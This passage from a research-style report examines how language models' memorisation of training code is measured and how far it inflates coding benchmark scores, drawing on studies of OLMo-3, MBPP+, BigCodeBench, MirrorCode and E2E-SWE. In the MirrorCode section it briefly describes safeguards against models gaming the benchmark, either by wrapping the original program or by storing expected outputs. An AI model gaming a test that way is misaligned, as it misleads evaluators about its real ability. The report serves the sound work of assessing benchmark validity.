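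Outsiders cannot get even one unexposed model for a commercial system. They would need to know what the system was trained on and have a second version trained without the code in question, and developers of closed models generally publish neither. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points out that without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it occurred many times in training.

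Wei and colleagues trained the kind of model pair that would settle this, but on English text rather than code. They trained both models in the same way on the same text, except that they inserted extra passages into the second model's text. They chose at random whether each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the inserted passages were no simpler on average than the ones left out. Their largest training run used 500 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3.

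### The OLMo-3 study

Meeus and colleagues made the comparison for code, using models whose developers publish their training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Their main example is OLMo-3, in versions with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. After its main training, OLMo-3 had a further training stage on 100 billion tokens that included a large amount of code. They used the checkpoint from before this stage as the unexposed model and the one from after it as the exposed model.

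They also tested two older code models. StarCoder is StarCoderBase with extra training on Python, so StarCoderBase is its unexposed counterpart. For CrystalCoder, they compared checkpoints from before and after its last training phase.

The test functions had bodies of 10 to 50 lines. A language model selected the 7–10% of sampled functions that seemed to contain a company's or product's own logic, rejecting textbook algorithms and coursework. Each prompt gave the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no docstring. Meeus and colleagues counted an output as near-verbatim if its BLEU score, which measures shared short n-grams, was at least 0.75.

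One set of 5,000 functions came from CraneCode, a collection of public Python code that a language model had cleaned up and rewritten. The exposed OLMo-3 32B reproduced 1.6% of them nearly word for word, and the unexposed model reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5%, about 25 functions, met the definition of counterfactual memorisation.

The unexposed model also reproduced about 55 of the 80 functions that the exposed model reproduced, so most of the raw overlap did not depend on the exposure being studied. A check without an unexposed model would have flagged all 80.

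Exposure may explain slightly fewer than 25 of the matches. The figures imply that the unexposed model reproduced about five functions that the exposed model did not, though rounding makes this number uncertain. Training on a function is unlikely to make a model worse at reproducing it, so these cases are probably due to chance. If chance also accounts for about five of the 25 functions that only the exposed model reproduced, exposure explains about 20 of the 80 matches.

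The other 55 matches are not necessarily convergence. The unexposed model is unexposed only to the later training stage and may have seen copies of the same functions before that, so the comparison measures what the later stage added and can't rule out earlier memorisation. Earlier memorisation may be why the unexposed model reproduced as much as 4.3% of one set of Rust functions.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much models recall on a benchmark like Commit0. Such a benchmark also gives the model docstrings and unit tests, so an unexposed model would match the original more often. Popular libraries have far more public copies than a randomly chosen function, so an exposed model would probably recall more of them.

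### The same behaviour in different text

A model can also memorise what a function does and write it differently. Researchers who study duplicated code, or clones, have long distinguished copies by how much of the text survives. Meeus and colleagues use a classification from a 2007 survey by Roy and Cordy, applied here to the `flatten` function from earlier sections:

| Clone type | What differs | Example with `flatten` | 10-gram containment |
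|---|---|---|---|
| I | Spacing and comments | An added comment | 100% if the check removes comments |
| II | Names as well | `row` renamed to `r` | 0% |
| III | Some statements | `list` changed to `tuple` | 52% |
| IV | The whole text, but not the behaviour | The same job done with a `while` loop and an index | Close to 0% |

A model shows functional memorisation when it reproduces the behaviour of a function it saw in training, but in different text, and a model that never saw the function does not reproduce that behaviour. Meeus and colleagues require that the exposed model's output has a BLEU score below 0.75 and behaves like the training function, and that the unexposed model's output behaves differently. Code with only simple renaming can meet the BLEU requirement, since the version of `flatten` with `r` scores just below 0.75.

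To compare behaviour, one has to run the functions, which is difficult for code taken out of its project. A function may need a database, a web service or an object that another file defines. Meeus and colleagues gave this work to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, in these steps:

1. The agent reads the original function and designs ten inputs that between them reach its different branches. Its instructions forbid it to look at the models' versions at this stage.
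2. It builds whatever the function needs to run, including stand-ins for missing databases and web services.
3. It runs the original and both models' versions on each input, and records everything observable from outside, such as returned values, errors, printed text and changes to objects.
4. It calculates the share of inputs on which each model's version did the same as the original. A share of 80% or more counts as a match.

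A result counts only if the original runs on at least eight of the inputs, produces at least two different outcomes and executes at least 80% of its lines. The agent got a usable result for about 90% of the functions in most sets and about 80% in Rust. When a language model wrote the inputs and supporting code without an agent's repeated attempts, this worked for at most 12.8% of the CraneCode functions.

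The study's main example is a function that calculates a salesperson's commission. The prompt contained only its signature, `calculate_commission_rate` with two arguments, a city and a sales volume. The original function has rates for three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Sofia, the rate is 5% on sales up to 500, 7% up to 1,000, 8% up to 10,000 and 12% above that. The function stores each limit with its rate and goes through the list until it finds the rate that applies.

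The exposed model wrote a function with the same three cities, the same limits and all twelve rates as the reference. But it stored only the rates in its table and chose among them with a chain of `if` and `elif` statements. Its function behaved the same way as the reference on 80% of the inputs, despite a BLEU score of only 0.26. The unexposed model invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its function matched the reference on none of the inputs.

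Nothing in the signature suggests Bulgaria or a rate of 14.5% for large sales in Plovdiv. These arbitrary details are as strong a sign of recall as the Astropy comment in OpenAI's probes, but a 10-gram check would probably find little overlap because the model arranged them differently.

Across all the models and languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met the definition of functional memorisation.

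| Exposed model | Memorised nearly word for word | Memorised in function only |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 32B, five languages | 0.3–1.0% | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo-3 7B, five languages | Up to 50% lower than for 32B | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B, Python | 0.4–0.8% | 0.3–0.5% |

The low functional rates for StarCoder and CrystalCoder may partly reflect weaker coding ability. A model that has memorised a function's logic but writes code that fails to run will not pass the behaviour test.

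The text and behaviour tests mostly flagged different functions. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged for OLMo-3 32B, and 66.9% of the functions it flagged did not behave like the original.

The 66.9% are not all false alarms. In one case, the exposed model reproduced a function that fetches book ratings from Goodreads. It gave the same web address and the same path through the returned data, and scored 0.88 on BLEU. But it replaced the original's secret access key with a variable, so the two versions behaved differently on every input. The unexposed model wrote a different address and a different path. The exposed model had memorised this function by any ordinary standard, but its version failed the behaviour test because of one value.

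The 92.2% is the more troubling figure for a benchmark, because low n-gram overlap does not prove that a model worked out the solution itself.

### Duplicates and the two kinds of memorisation

Repetition in the training data seems to encourage both kinds of memorisation, but the form of the repetition matters. Meeus and colleagues counted two sorts of near-duplicate in OLMo-3's later training data. Textual duplicates share many 5-grams with a function. Semantic duplicates share few but are very close to it in meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model. The table gives the average counts for Python.

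| Output of the exposed model | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text as the original | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

When Meeus and colleagues considered both counts together, textual duplicates were the main predictor of matching text and semantic duplicates were the main predictor of matching behaviour in all five languages. The commission function fits this pattern, since its closest semantic duplicates contain very similar logic, arranged differently. A model that has seen the same set of rates written in several ways may learn the rates without memorising any one version of the code.

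Task difficulty could also explain this result, because common tasks have many semantic duplicates and are easier to solve without recall. These groups depend only on what the exposed model wrote, so they include functions that the unexposed model could write too. Repeating the analysis with only the functions that the unexposed model got wrong would help separate recall from task difficulty.

The examples also suggest that the filter for a company's own logic let through some programming exercises. One function decides on a speeding ticket and allows the driver an extra 5 on their birthday. Another checks whether a cinema clerk can give everyone in a queue the right change. Exercises like these circulate in many versions, so functional memorisation would be more likely for them than for code found only in one company's files.

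In any case, removing textual duplicates from training data, as developers routinely do, will leave most semantic duplicates in place.

### Cheaper ways to find matching behaviour

The agent needs two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster measures could replace it. They used the 4,510 CraneCode functions with a usable result, 89 of which matched the original's behaviour. They set each measure to wrongly flag 1% of the functions that did not match, or about 44.

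At that setting, the text measures found between 26% and 29% of the 89 matching functions. BLEU, the best of them, found about 26, and only 37% of the functions it flagged were real matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge whether two functions had the same logic, did best overall. It found about 61 (68%), and about 58% of the functions it flagged were real matches.

The 68% is probably a best case. With differently worded instructions, the same model found as few as 37%. Another judge, Llama 3.3 70B, found up to 60% on CraneCode, but its best results on the other five sets of functions ranged from 26% to 41%. These tests also measured only how well each judge recognised matching behaviour, which doesn't show whether the match came from recall. A judge therefore still needs an unexposed model's output for comparison.

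### Removing text and training again

It is also unclear what it means for a model to have seen the commission function. A model trained on five rewritten versions of the function, but never on the original, would have seen the original's contents without seeing its text. Developers usually decide this by counting n-grams. Under a common definition, a text is a member of the training data if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any training document.

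In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition by removing training text and retraining. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted where it produced the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

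The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When Liu and colleagues also deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 sequences.

Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences that the new models could still complete, and found near-copies of all of them in the training data. An exact search can miss a copy with one changed character, but a model can still learn the original from it. After the stricter deletion, most of the sequences that the models could still complete were predictable, such as a list of dates in December, which a model can continue by counting. They found no case in which a model had invented a distinctive passage that happened to match a deleted one.

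Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an earlier OLMo family. They deleted 1,000 sequences that the original model could complete, and the retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences the original model could complete were software licences and other standard text. A licence notice is often at the top of a source file, so a check that includes comments could find a long exact match that is not evidence about the code below it.

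These results make it hard to choose a value of n for the definition. With n = 50, a text can count as absent from the training data even though the model can recite it. With n = 6, nearly any function would count as present, because unrelated projects share many short runs of code.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. Liu and colleagues took recent articles and posts, created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, and trained existing models on them. In some versions they replaced tokens with random ones at short intervals, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. None of the versions shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original, but many of the trained models could reproduce it. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded when every second token was random.

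A developer's report that its training data shares no 13-grams with a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned the answers. The problem is less serious when someone compares a model's output with the reference implementation. A long, distinctive match still indicates that the model got the text from its training data, although it may have learned it from a near-copy rather than the original file. The difference matters little for a benchmark score, since a near-copy also contains the solution.

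### What an approximate comparison can miss

Near-copies also make comparison with an unexposed model miss memorisation. Suppose 200 public projects contain the same parser, and a developer removes one copy and trains again. The new model can learn the parser from the other 199, so the counterfactual score is close to zero even though both models reproduce the parser from memory. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes the same effect. Zhang and colleagues measured it in news articles with near-duplicates, where articles with more duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39).

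This matters a lot for benchmarks because they tend to use popular libraries with many public copies. A model's developer can keep such a library out of the training data only by also removing its forks, its past versions and the copies inside other projects.

Other differences between the two models can make memorisation look larger than it is. OLMo-3's later training stage added 100 billion tokens, which probably made it better at programming in general. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent memorisation could be improved skill. They limited this effect by giving the models no description of what each function should do. Greater skill would not enable a model to produce the commission rates for Plovdiv, but it might lead to a more conventional function.

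Testing both checkpoints on similar functions that neither had trained on would show how large this effect is. If the later checkpoint reproduced 0.2% of them and the earlier one did not, then about 0.2 points of the 0.5% on CraneCode would come from better coding or chance.

The timing of exposure also affects the result. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text that appears only early in training. OLMo-3 was exposed to the code in a late stage of training, so its memorisation rates may be higher than for code seen once near the beginning. A popular library's code, by contrast, is likely to appear throughout training.

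Meeus and colleagues also didn't test anything like an agent working on a benchmark. Their models continued a piece of code in one attempt, whereas an agent plans, runs tests and revises. Further training into an assistant doesn't necessarily remove what a model has memorised. Pappu and colleagues found that most examples memorised during an earlier stage of training stayed memorised after training on human preferences. But the comparison of completions doesn't show how often an agent draws on memorised code while solving a task.

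A developer could get a cleaner answer from a single training run by randomly choosing half of a benchmark's libraries and excluding them, along with their near-copies, from the training data. It could then compare how much the model's output overlaps with the reference implementations in each half. Like the tests with newer tasks, this compares different code, but because the split is random, the halves would not differ systematically in difficulty or style. With only 54 libraries, as in Commit0, they could still differ by chance, and trying another split would require another training run.

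Bordt and Pawelczyk show that such an experiment need not disrupt normal training. They ran ten experiments in one training run, changing 1.8% of the data in total, with little effect on the model's general performance. In one, they inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Four copies of each question raised the model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

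## Tests that change the task or the programming language

Changing the task is much cheaper than training an unexposed model, and it works with any model, including commercial ones. If a small change makes the remembered answer wrong, a model that still gives that answer is probably relying on memory or habit. Researchers can also ask a model to rebuild a program in another programming language, so that copying the original text would not work.

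### Small changes that make the old answer wrong

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered two sets of short Python problems, MBPP+ (378 tasks) and the harder BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (previously titled *Memorize or Generalize?*). They had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution while keeping the function's arguments and general structure. GPT-5 then edited the task description to match the new code and was told to leave the rest of the wording alone.

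One MBPP+ task is to write a function that converts a number to binary, so that 8 becomes `1000`. In the altered version, the function must return the digits in reverse order, so that 8 becomes `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight code model, solved the original task and failed the altered one.

If the altered tasks were harder than the originals, a lower score on them would be weak evidence of memorisation. Four experienced Python programmers therefore compared each altered task with its original, without seeing the models' results. They rated 91% of the altered MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the altered BigCodeBench tasks as similar in difficulty to the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between easier and harder.

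### Combining similarity with lost accuracy

A wrong answer to an altered task may be the old solution or just a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two measurements into a Harmful Memorization Index:

- Similarity = how closely the model's answers to the altered tasks resemble the original reference solutions, from 0 to 1
- Relative loss = 1 − (pass@1 on altered tasks / pass@1 on original tasks), or 0 if the model does better on the altered tasks
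- Index = similarity × relative loss

Similarity is the average of token edit similarity and a score comparing the code's grammatical structure. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 38.0% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and 19.6% of the altered ones, a relative loss of 48%. Its average similarity was about 0.27, so its index was 0.27 × 0.48, or 0.13.

The index multiplies the two measurements, so a model that reuses the old structure and adapts it correctly scores zero. This improves on n-gram overlap, which would count that reuse as a sign of copying.

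But multiplying two averages can hide which answers were similar. Suppose two models each solve all 100 original tasks and fail 50 of the altered ones. The first model's failed answers have a similarity of 0.1 and its correct answers 0.5, while the second model's failed answers have a similarity of 0.5 and its correct answers 0.1. Both models have an average similarity of 0.3 and an index of 0.15, although only the second tends to fail by repeating old code. Zhang and colleagues also report a version that multiplies similarity and failure task by task, which gives 0.05 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

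A more basic problem is that the correct new answer also resembles the old solution. Suppose an altered version of the `flatten` task asks for rows that are tuples instead of lists. The memorised function would have an edit similarity of 100% with the original, and the correct new function would have 97%. Similarity hardly separates the two, and it can't tell the old answer from a new mistake in the same few tokens.

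Running the original unit tests on each failed answer would be a more direct check, because it would separate two kinds of failure that the index does not distinguish. On the altered binary task, code that returns `1000` for 8 gives the old answer, while code that returns `0b0001` reflects the change but contains a different mistake.

### Results by model and benchmark

The models lost little accuracy on the altered MBPP+ tasks, apart from the smallest ones, and a lot on BigCodeBench.

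| Model | MBPP+ relative loss | MBPP+ index | BigCodeBench relative loss | BigCodeBench index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 0.072 | Too few solved | Too few solved |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 0.060 | 58% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 0.024 | 48% | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 0.011 | 37% | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0.000 | 39% | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.002 | 44% | 0.095 |
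| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0.000 | 37% | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3% | 0.008 | 40% | 0.093 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model solved 75% of the original MBPP+ tasks and 77% of the altered ones. The model may well have memorised some solutions because MBPP+ is well known, but it evidently still adapted to the changes. As the Qwen models got larger, their similarity to the old solutions often stayed level or rose, even as they lost less accuracy on the altered tasks. Someone who measured only similarity might have concluded that the larger models relied more on memory.

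On BigCodeBench, even the best models lost more than a third of their accuracy, but their answers weren't especially close to the old solutions. Average similarity was 0.27 for the general Qwen2.5 models and 0.32 for the versions specialised in code. The differences between models in the index therefore come mostly from lost accuracy, which could have several causes.

The type of change also affected scores. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter code model's score fell from 73% to 55% when a rule or limit in the task changed, such as when a loop had to skip every second item. Its score rose from 72% to 76% when the change reversed the logic, such as by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. A model that only recited memorised answers would fail after either kind of change, so the results fit better with some changes being harder to notice or implement.

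The newest of these models dates from 2025, so current models may adapt much better on BigCodeBench, as the larger Qwen models already did on MBPP+.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

GPT-5 wrote the altered descriptions, so models might have struggled with its writing style rather than the new requirements. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing their meaning, solutions or tests. On MBPP+, none of the six general Qwen2.5 models lost any accuracy. On BigCodeBench, the average loss was 5%, compared with 46% when the meaning changed, so wording can explain only a small part of the drop.

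Paraphrasing a problem is a poor test for recall, because a memorised solution is still correct. It can catch a model that retrieves the solution only when it sees the original wording, but a model that recognises the binary-conversion task in any wording will pass by reciting a stored solution. If scores don't drop after paraphrasing, that therefore rules out only recall that depends on the original wording.

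The rewording check also doesn't rule out flawed tests as a cause of some of the loss on BigCodeBench, because the reworded tasks kept their original tests while the altered tasks needed new ones. If some of the new tests required details missing from the new descriptions, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, correct solutions would fail and the loss would look larger. This is less likely on MBPP+, because Zhang and colleagues kept the original test inputs and only recalculated the expected outputs.

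### The effect of fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues state that their index does not show whether a task or its solution was in a model's training data. Their fine-tuning experiment illustrates why. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on four fifths of BigCodeBench, using task descriptions paired with reference solutions, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

After this training, the model's similarity to the original solutions on the altered test tasks rose from 0.19 to 0.41, and the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18, although the fine-tuning data contained none of the test solutions. The model had probably learned the general style of BigCodeBench solutions. It also solved slightly more of the original test tasks, up from 25.9% to 27.6%.

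They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only when its code passed all the tests and didn't use the reference solutions as training targets. Similarity then rose only to 0.22 and the index to 0.08.

The doubling in similarity is the paper's most important result for measuring overlap. A model's code can become much more similar to a benchmark's reference implementations because the model has learned from other solutions in the same style, without memorising the ones in the test. Training on large numbers of pull requests could have a similar effect.

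### Changing the buggy code in Defects4J

Researchers in automatic program repair had already tested models on altered tasks. In one experiment, they heavily changed the buggy code in Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs, and checked whether models still produced the original fix. Models did so for many of the bugs, and existing methods for detecting memorisation performed poorly.

The strength of this evidence depends on the bug. If the changes made the original fix wrong, a model that still gives that fix is very likely recalling it. But if the bug is a `<` that should be `<=`, the same one-token repair may still be correct after everything around it has changed.

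### Rebuilding a program in another language

A model can reproduce the whole design of a function in another language with almost no overlap in text. Here is the report's `flatten` example in JavaScript:

```javascript
function* flatten(rows) {
  for (const row of rows) {
    if (Array.isArray(row)) {
      yield* row;
    } else {
      console.warn("skipped");
    }
  }
}
```

The logic, variable names and warning match those in the Python version. But the longest run of tokens the two versions share is the four-token `flatten(rows)`, so even a 5-gram check finds 0% overlap.

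Changing the programming language makes recall harder to detect, but may not make it much less useful. A model could remember the original source and translate it while writing, or remember only the design, such as how the program divides up its input or which algorithm it uses. Functional memorisation would also carry over, since the commission rates for Plovdiv are the same in any language.

Some evidence of recall survives translation. If the new version has the same unusual names for internal functions, or the same odd constant in a place that doesn't affect the output, the model probably memorised them from the original. Matching error messages are weaker evidence when the model can run the original program, because it can copy them from the program's output.

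### MirrorCode

The most ambitious test of this sort is *MirrorCode* (2026), which Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It uses 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. For each one, the model has to write a program that produces exactly the same output. It gets documentation and example tests, and can run the original program with any input but can't read the original's code.

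Epoch AI describes several measures the benchmark uses to prevent cheating, though none of them stops a model from recalling memorised code. The model has no internet access, and the original program is absent during grading, so the model can't submit a wrapper around it. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a program that merely stores the expected outputs would fail them.

The public release includes 22 of the programs, with a task for each in six programming languages. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 larger programs and usually asks models to write in Go, a mainstream language, and Ada, for which they have seen much less code. Many of the tasks therefore require a different language from the original program's.

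Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark counts a task as solved only at 100%.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that for 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run passed every test, and for four more, the best run passed over 99% of the tests. He also reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several languages. A model can't paste Go code into an Ada program, so at least some of these versions required substantial new code, whether or not the models remembered the original.

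### What the memorisation screen can show

Epoch AI acknowledges that models have probably seen the source code of these open-source programs. It therefore screened the programs for memorisation and compared the results with the models' success at rebuilding them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs for which the screen found evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

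The successes on programs that passed the screen are the stronger half of the argument. If a model rebuilt a program it hadn't memorised, it can do such work without recall. This inference holds only if the screen misses very little, and a model that can't recite a program's source might still remember its file formats, its algorithms or an article about its design.

The failures on flagged programs show that memorisation wasn't enough for success, but they don't show that it made no difference. A model could have memorised a fifth of a large program, which would save a lot of work, and still fail on the rest.

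Program size makes the comparison harder to interpret. Models are more likely to have memorised parts of large, popular programs, but these programs are also harder to rebuild. According to Clark, models struggled most with ruff, a tool for checking and formatting Python code. Models have probably memorised some of ruff because it is popular, but its many detailed rules make its behaviour difficult to copy exactly.

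An invented example shows how this could hide a large effect. Suppose recall raises a model's chance of rebuilding a small program from 60% to 90%, and a large one from 10% to 40%. The screen flags ten of 25 programs, two small and eight large. The other 15 are 12 small programs and three large ones.

| Group | Small programs | Large programs | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
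| Flagged | 2 at 90% | 8 at 40% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 12 at 60% | 3 at 10% | 7.5 of 15 | 50% |

The two groups have the same success rate, even though recall raises every flagged program's chance of success by 30 percentage points. These numbers would also produce many flagged failures and unflagged successes, the pattern that Epoch AI cites. That pattern is therefore compatible with either a large effect of memorisation or no effect.

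Comparing flagged and unflagged programs of similar size would help, but with only 25 programs there may be few good matches. Another option is to compare results across languages. Models will generally do better in Go than in Ada, whatever they remember. If recalled text also helps, that gap should be wider for programs originally written in Go than for those originally written in, say, C. This comparison would not detect recall of a design, which should help in both languages.

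### ProgramBench and the forced change of language

Yang and colleagues let models choose the programming language on ProgramBench, and in exactly half of the runs the models chose the original program's language. The instructions require models to work from the program's behaviour alone, even if they recognise the program.

They don't report an n-gram comparison or a separate memorisation screen. The closest test is an experiment that required code in a different programming language from the original's, so that models couldn't simply reproduce code from training. If models had relied heavily on recalled code, scores should have fallen.

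With a forced switch of language, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not reliably choose the language they perform best in, so forcing a switch sometimes helps.

The test has little power for GPT-5.4, which already wrote 79% of its solutions in Python when it could choose the language. Almost all the originals are in Rust, Go, C or C++, so the new rule affected at most about a fifth of its runs. The rule affected the two Opus models much more because they usually chose Rust or Go. Their lower scores could mean that they lost the benefit of recalled code, or just that they write better programs in Rust and Go than in the alternatives.

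Repeating the experiment on programs published after the models' training ended would help separate these explanations. If Opus 4.7 lost as much on programs it couldn't have seen, recall would not explain the loss.

### How the rebuilt programs differ from the originals

Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of the models' programs with that of the originals. They used only the 207 of 1,800 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, because comparing a working program with a fragment would be misleading. The figures for functions below are for Claude Opus 4.7, and the rest are for all nine models.

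| Median | Models' programs | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,173 | 3,068 |
| Code files | 3 | 15 |
| Levels of folders | 1 | 2 |
| Functions (Opus 4.7) | 39 | 133 |
| Lines per function (Opus 4.7) | 29 | 25 |

The models put most of their code into one or a few files, and wrote fewer and longer functions than the original programmers. In 85% of these runs, the model's program was shorter than the original. This is good evidence that the models weren't reproducing whole projects from memory, because a model that recalled a project file by file would tend to keep its layout.

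The evidence is much weaker for individual functions. A model could recall an 80-line parser exactly and put it inside a single large file, and none of these measurements would detect it. The 207 runs also cover only 88 of the 200 programs, and larger programs are probably underrepresented because models do better on simpler ones.

An n-gram check like the one Ding and colleagues ran on E2E-SWE would be possible for solutions written in the same language as the original. The check should use containment, because the models' programs are usually much shorter than the originals.

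## When recall makes a benchmark score misleading

Recall doesn't always make a benchmark score misleading. A model may recall code on only a few tasks, or recall code that it could have written anyway. The amount that recall adds to a score is:

inflation = share of tasks with recall × (pass rate on those tasks with recall − pass rate on the same tasks without recall)

Suppose a model recalls code on 20% of a benchmark's tasks and passes 80% of those tasks. Recall adds 2 percentage points to its benchmark score if it would have passed 70% of those tasks without recall, and 14 points if it would have passed only 10%.

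An overlap check can help estimate the share of tasks with recall, and the benchmark results give the pass rate on those tasks. The pass rate the model would have on them without recall is much harder to estimate, because outsiders have no version of a commercial model that was trained without the benchmark's solutions.

An inflated score misleads people who use it to predict how well a model will handle software it hasn't seen. A company with a private codebase wants that prediction, and the model's memory of public projects won't help much on the company's code. Memory of common patterns will help, so only recall specific to the benchmark's projects counts as inflation.

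Score inflation from recall matters much less if the claim is only that a model can produce a particular program. When Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for MirrorCode, the resulting toolkit worked, regardless of how much of the original the model recalled.

### Overlap and pass rates on E2E-SWE

Ding and colleagues measured overlap and success on the same tasks for 13 recent models. Each of E2E-SWE's 186 specifications describes the behaviour that the tests check but leaves the internal design to the model. The median specification has about 17,000 characters, and the median task has 38 hidden tests. The model has up to four hours to write the project, which must then install in a fresh container.

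The models may have trained on the original repositories, but probably not on the new specifications and tests. Meta published E2E-SWE in October, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026.

The pass rates below are averages over four runs. The containment figures use 12-grams and come from one run per model.

| Model | Pass@1 | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
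|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.6% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 |
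| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.5% | 0 | 0 |

When nearly all of a model's 12-grams appear in the reference implementation, the model has almost certainly recalled it rather than converged on the same code independently. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its containment never exceeded 14.4%, so the specifications evidently leave plenty of room for working code that looks different from the original.

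Low overlap doesn't rule out functional memorisation, though, so GPT-5.6 Sol may still have remembered how some of the projects work.

High overlap is new in the Claude Opus models. Opus 4.6 had no tasks above 50% overlap, while Opus 4.8 had 24, and the pass rate rose by 29.3 points between the two. Those 24 tasks make up 12.9% of the benchmark, so even if Opus 4.8 passed all of them purely from memory, at least 16 points of the rise, more than half, came from other tasks.

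For the three models with the most tasks above 50% overlap, Ding and colleagues then compared pass rates on those tasks and on the rest. Fable 5 did 0.6 points worse on the high-overlap tasks, Opus 5 did 9.6 points better and Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better. They conclude that substantial overlap is far from a guarantee of success.

Recall can inflate a benchmark score without guaranteeing success, as long as it makes success more likely. A model can copy a lot and still fail. For example, it may copy half the project correctly and make a mistake in the other half, or it may recall an older version that lacks a feature the tests check.

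### Adjusting the score of Claude Opus 5

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much recall could have added to Opus 5's score. Ding and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it mixes overlap from one run with a pass rate from four runs.

Opus 5 had containment above 50% on 25 of the 186 tasks (13.4%). Its overall pass rate was 67.7%, and its pass rate was 9.6 points higher on these flagged tasks than on the others. These figures imply that it passed about 76.0% of the flagged tasks and 66.4% of the others.

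One adjustment is to drop the flagged tasks, which lowers the score by 1.3 points to 66.4%. This assumes that, without recall, Opus 5 would have done as well on the flagged tasks as on the others.

A much harsher adjustment is to count every flagged pass as a failure. Opus 5 passed about 19 of the 25 flagged tasks, so its score falls by about 10 points, to 57.5%. This assumes it would have failed all 25 without recall, which is very unlikely for a model that passes two thirds of the other tasks. If it would have passed a third of the flagged tasks without recall, its score is inflated by about 6 points.

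The same calculation for the other two models gives similar ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol has no flagged tasks, so its score stays the same.

| Model | Reported pass@1 | Flagged tasks dropped | Flagged passes counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 65.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% |

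Recall that the 50% threshold can detect therefore doesn't account for most of any of these scores. But it could still affect the ranking, since GPT-5.6 Sol moves from third place to first under the harsher adjustment.

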